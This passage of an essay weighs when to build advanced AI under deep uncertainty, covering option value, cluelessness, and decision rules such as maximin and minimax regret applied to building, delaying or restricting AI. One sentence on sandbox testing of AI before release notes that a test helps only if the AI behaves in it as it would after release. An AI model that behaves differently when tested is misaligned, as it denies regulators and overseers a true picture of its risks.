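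Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He says someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But someone who knew nothing about AI would then give 50 per cent each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", and these can't all be right. Ignorance therefore doesn't justify a low probability or any particular high one. Alexander bases his actual estimate for extinction, 33 per cent, on arguments about AI.

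Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks the danger doesn't depend on any specific forecast. He expects most of the possible outcomes to be terrible by human standards if machines more capable than people end up steering the future. If there were a hundred possible scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance, and everyone died in thirty of them, the chance of extinction would be 30 per cent. So Cowen could be right that every detailed story is improbable and still be wrong about the total risk. Agnosticism can't settle whether most of the scenarios do end badly, because that depends on facts about AI.

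Cowen also applies his agnosticism selectively. He predicts that AI will bring large benefits, that it may prolong American dominance and that countries won't cooperate to control it. If long-run forecasts are hopeless, these are no more reliable than the gloomy ones.

### No option keeps things as they are

Cowen's best point is that refusing to build AI has dangers too. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had ignored history and the problem of China. Nobody can choose an ordinary, stable future, so it is the wrong thing to compare AI with.

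People are already dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die without it.

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Building it now would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

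Bostrom counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living, while a ten-year delay would harm them very little. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, building AI as soon as possible is often a mistake. On his figures, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year before superintelligence arrives. If launching it now had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut that chance by about 2 percentage points. At a 90 per cent risk, a cut of a fifth of a point would be enough, because launching now would probably kill everyone anyway. At a 1 per cent risk, no amount of safety progress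 could justify waiting a whole year. Bostrom's usual advice is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully.

The lack of a safe status quo removes a reason for always waiting, but it isn't a reason for always going ahead. Mowshowitz uses the analogy of an aeroplane that may not land safely. If everybody will eventually have to board some aeroplane, that is a reason to work on aeroplane safety first.

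Aschenbrenner makes a similar complaint about the choice between stasis and the plunge. He recalls that in March 2020 Germany's health minister said covid was nothing to worry about, then about two days later said it was inevitable, and concluded both times that there was nothing to do. The arrival of the virus was more or less fixed by then, but the number of deaths wasn't, and vaccines saved millions of lives.

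### Putting a number on fixity

People can take the possibility of a fixed outcome into account without deciding whether they believe in it. Let *q* be the probability that the long-run outcome is decision-independent for whoever is choosing. If it is open instead, waiting improves it by *D* on average. Waiting also costs *c* in either case, for instance in lost income or delayed benefits. Waiting is then worthwhile when

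(1 − *q*)*D* > *c*.

If *D* is 100 and *c* is 5, someone who is 90 per cent sure that the outcome is fixed expects to gain 10 by waiting, which is more than the cost. Someone who is 97 per cent sure expects to gain only 3 and should go ahead. The decision changes at 95 per cent, and at other values it changes elsewhere:

| Gain if the outcome is open (*D*) | Cost of waiting (*c*) | Wait if *q* is below |
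|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |

A high probability that the outcome is fixed lowers the stakes of the choice but doesn't remove them. If an open outcome could include everyone's death, a person would have to be extremely sure of determinism to ignore that possibility.

The value of *q* depends on who is choosing and which outcome is at issue. A single firm in a race should use a higher *q* than a government that could stop all the firms. The firm should also use a higher *q* for whether anyone builds AI than for how safe the winning design is.

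The cost of waiting, *c*, depends on which outcome is fixed. If AI is bound to arrive and cure diseases, more people die of those diseases with every year of delay. But if it is bound to kill everyone, a year's delay gives 8 billion people another year to live. In that case *c* is negative, and waiting makes sense even if *q* is 100 per cent.

The gain *D* depends on what people do with the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose AI has just become able to do all software engineering. At full speed, the AI would surpass top human experts 18 months later, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes that figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement. A regulator wants to keep the risk to roughly 1 per cent a month. By the end, the risk without protection would be 57 times this limit, so safety researchers would have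 to halve it almost six times.

The safety research needed to keep the risk under the limit would take about 17 months if the laboratory used all its computing power for it. But a foreign rival would catch up in a year if the laboratory stood still, so development can take at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can both keep the risk under the limit and stay ahead of the rival. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, the laboratory can do safety research first and develop the AI afterwards, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 8 per cent. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so two people could accept everything else in the model and still disagree about whether to delay.

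### Acting as if choices matter

Some people think they can avoid estimating *q*. They reason that if the outcome is fixed, nothing we do makes any difference, so we lose nothing by acting as if it were open, and if it is open, we may gain a great deal.

This is good advice for choosing between two actions that cost the same and have the same effects if the outcome is fixed. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for AI safety and must choose between two projects. If the outcome is fixed, both projects are equally useless, so whatever the value of *q*, the foundation can ignore that possibility and choose the project that would achieve more if the outcome is open.

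The advice to act as if the outcome is open fails when acting means giving up something valuable. A researcher who leaves a medical career to campaign about AI loses the good she would have done as a doctor, even if the campaign could never have succeeded. The advice also fails when the outcome is fixed but people can still change when it happens. If AI would have cured her patients anyway, a successful campaign for a two-year delay does them serious harm.

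The most awkward cases are those in which acting makes an open outcome worse. Suppose a careful company is considering leaving the race to build advanced AI. If the outcome is open, its exit has a 40 per cent chance of persuading others to slow down, which does 60 units of good, and a 60 per cent chance of letting a careless rival take its place, which does 50 units of harm. On average, leaving does 6 units of net harm, so assuming that choices matter would give the company a reason to stay.

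It is also hard to tell which open cases deserve the most attention. Some people focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives very soon, because the risk is higher then and fewer people are preparing for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that a later arrival gives people more time to gather resources and understand the problem, so their efforts might achieve more. It concludes that whether to focus on early or late arrival depends partly on which problem someone works on.

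### What waiting can buy

Economists have explained precisely why postponing an irreversible choice can be worthwhile. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Their idea is easiest to understand with two time periods.

Suppose a planner could flood a valley for a dam. The dam would earn 4 in the first period and 6 in the second. If the valley is still unflooded in the second period, it will be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. The planner will find out which before that period begins.

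| | Valley proves valuable | Valley proves worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never build it | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, then decide | 18 | 6 | 12 |

A planner who had to decide once and for all would build the dam, since 10 is more than 9. But waiting is better than either, because the planner can then flood the valley only if it turns out not to be valuable. Learning adds 3 to the value of leaving the valley alone, and economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since this planner cares only about averages.

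The OECD notes that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connects the idea with later work on business investment, which also assumes that waiting resolves the uncertainty. If the planner would learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 9, and it would be better to build at once. Waiting would be better only if the chance of learning were above one in three.

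Someone else may also act first. Suppose a rival might flood the valley during the first period, leaving the planner with nothing. Waiting is then better only if the chance of this is below one in six.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Whether a pause in AI would teach people anything depends on how they discover its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. But Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that this conclusion can reverse if people discover harms only by using AI, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner.

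Gans's argument works for harms that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. It is dangerous to follow for harms that nobody could reverse, because people might have no chance to use what they learned from the first one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) suggests a compromise in which a regulator can require developers to test an AI in a restricted setting, and then decides whether to release or withdraw it. This helps only if the AI behaves in the test as it would after release.

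*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and as time passes, but can never undo an expansion. If the company expands more slowly, it can still stop at a low level when bad news arrives. The paper shows that a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows can do well by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

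Bostrom similarly argues that a policy that responds to evidence is better than a fixed date. In one of his models, the initial risk from an AI is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, averaging 50. The chance that the AI fails a safety test equals its true risk. One failure raises the average estimate to about 80 per cent, and one pass lowers it to about 20. A government that had committed to a fixed launch date would get no benefit from the test.

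Rivals can make waiting pointless even when people would learn a lot from it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each competitor fears losing its independence if the other builds advanced AI first. Making the potential disaster worse doesn't persuade either of them to wait, because a competitor that waits may suffer the disaster anyway. The paper also describes models with more hopeful results, in which competitors hold back together until the way forward is clear.

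A pause might itself be hard to undo. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment, and that investors scared off by a pause might not come back. If so, a pause would end the chance to build AI soon. But wolajacy also expects computing to keep getting cheaper, which would let people try again later with less money. Cowen (2026) offers a relevant precedent, pointing out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. A long delay after a pause therefore seems plausible, but a permanent end to AI seems much less so.

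### Large effects of unknown sign

The formula for waiting works only if we can at least estimate *D*. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for the distant future. In 2000 James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit had no way of knowing whether the enormous effects of sparing her would be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

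Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that such cases are often harmless. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to expect someone who stopped one. These possibilities cancel out, so he could reasonably act on the effects he could see. Greaves called this *simple* cluelessness. *Complex* cluelessness occurs when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

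A pause in AI development would give safety researchers more time, but it might also help a dictatorship catch up. Longer negotiations might help governments learn to cooperate, or they might give a few officials lasting control over the technology. Nobody has a reliable method for adding up these effects over a thousand years.

Being clueless about *D* is different from thinking *D* is zero. If *D* were zero, a small extra benefit would make one option better. But if *D* could reasonably be anything from −60 to 80, an extra benefit of 1 from waiting would only shift the range to −59 to 81, and the choice would be as hard as before. So a clueless person has less guidance than someone who believes the outcome is fixed, who can choose whatever is cheapest or most pleasant.

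Keeping options open helps only if the people who choose later know more than we do and use that knowledge well. If a pause in AI development left the final decision to a worse government, the extra options could be harmful.

Many people give more weight to effects within their own and their children's lifetimes, which they can estimate a little better. This seems reasonable for AI, because it could lead to the death of everyone now alive, which would matter a great deal even if nothing after this century counted.

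### Four ways to choose

People who can't agree on probabilities may still have to choose between building AI now, delaying it for safety work, and restricting it for decades. Suppose the results, on a scale where higher is better, are as follows:

| | AI is already safe | Time would make it safe | Time would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Delay, then build** | 90 | 80 | 0 |
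| **Restrict** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

One way is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI is already safe, and a 5 per cent chance of each of the other cases, gets 90 for building, 85 for delaying and 40 for restricting. Delaying is best, at 65, if the chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and restricting is best if they are 10, 10 and 80 per cent. This method uses all the information in the table, but people under deep uncertainty don't agree on the probabilities it needs.

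*Maximin* is the cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Restricting AI never scores below 40, while the other options can score 0, so someone using maximin would restrict AI without needing any probabilities. But they would do the same even if AI were 99.9 per cent likely to be safe.

The result also depends on which cases the table includes. Suppose we add a case in which a reckless rival ignores the restrictions and builds AI in secret, with scores of 30 for building, 20 for delaying and −20 for restricting. Restricting would then have the lowest worst-case score.

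Economists often apply worst-case reasoning to only part of a problem. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that work well whatever a company might secretly learn, and finds that a fixed tax on research up to a strict limit gives the best guarantee. The model's regulator still uses ordinary probabilities for what she expects to learn, so the most frightening scenario doesn't determine the whole decision.

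Under *minimax regret*, we compare each result with the best one possible in the same case, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the original table, the largest shortfall is 80 for building AI (in the case where time would have made it safe), 60 for restricting it, and 40 for delaying. Delay is therefore the best choice under this rule, and remains so when we add the reckless rival.

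*Robust decision-making*, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, is more a way of improving plans than a formula. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, find out where it fails and change it. In this example, delay fails when the extra time doesn't help, so they might propose delaying, testing the AI, and restricting it if the tests go badly. If that plan scored 90, 80 and 35 in the three futures, it would always be within 10 points of the best result. The 35 depends on perfect tests, and would drop to 17.5 on average if the tests missed the danger half the time.

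Such a plan also requires that people can stop when the tests go badly. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability *capability restraint* and distinguishes it from progress in safety and from measuring risk. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the views are his own.) A government could develop this ability now, for example by learning to monitor large data centres, before deciding whether to restrict anything. That would require giving up far less than a long pause would, so it would be worthwhile at a much higher *q*.

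### Where people actually disagree

Some disputes about AI policy are about *q*. When a friend asked in 2026 what could stop AI or slow it down significantly, Cowen answered, "Not much." Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project also thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence, but that they could delay it until 2040. A person could therefore have a high *q* for whether superintelligence arrives and a low *q* for whether the world is ready when it does.

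Other disputes are about *D*, including whether it is positive. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that if the leading companies paused now, weaker ones would catch up, and the closer competition would push everyone to take more risks. The post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, though Decker says his views are independent of it. Aschenbrenner opposed a six-month pause in 2023 partly because he thought companies would use it to prepare for a bigger training run. Both arguments assume that a pause would make the future worse or barely better, not that the future is fixed. A pause that covered every company and also banned preparations for bigger training runs would meet both objections.

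Bostrom and Häggström differ more about whose lives to count. If only people alive today matter, waiting does serious harm, because many of them will die before AI can help them. If future generations matter too, that harm is small compared with the value of avoiding extinction.

Some disagreements would remain even if people agreed about all of this. If there were a 90 per cent chance that AI is already safe, someone who relies on expected value would build it now, someone who minimises regret would delay, and someone who considers only the worst case would restrict it. More evidence about AI may not resolve their disagreement. Asking each of them what would change their mind would help identify its source. A person who would support a pause if China verifiably joined it is worried about rivals, and a person who would stop supporting one if safety research stalled is worried about *D*. Someone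 who would refuse to build AI at any risk above zero is using a different rule, and has to defend it given that every other option also carries some risk.
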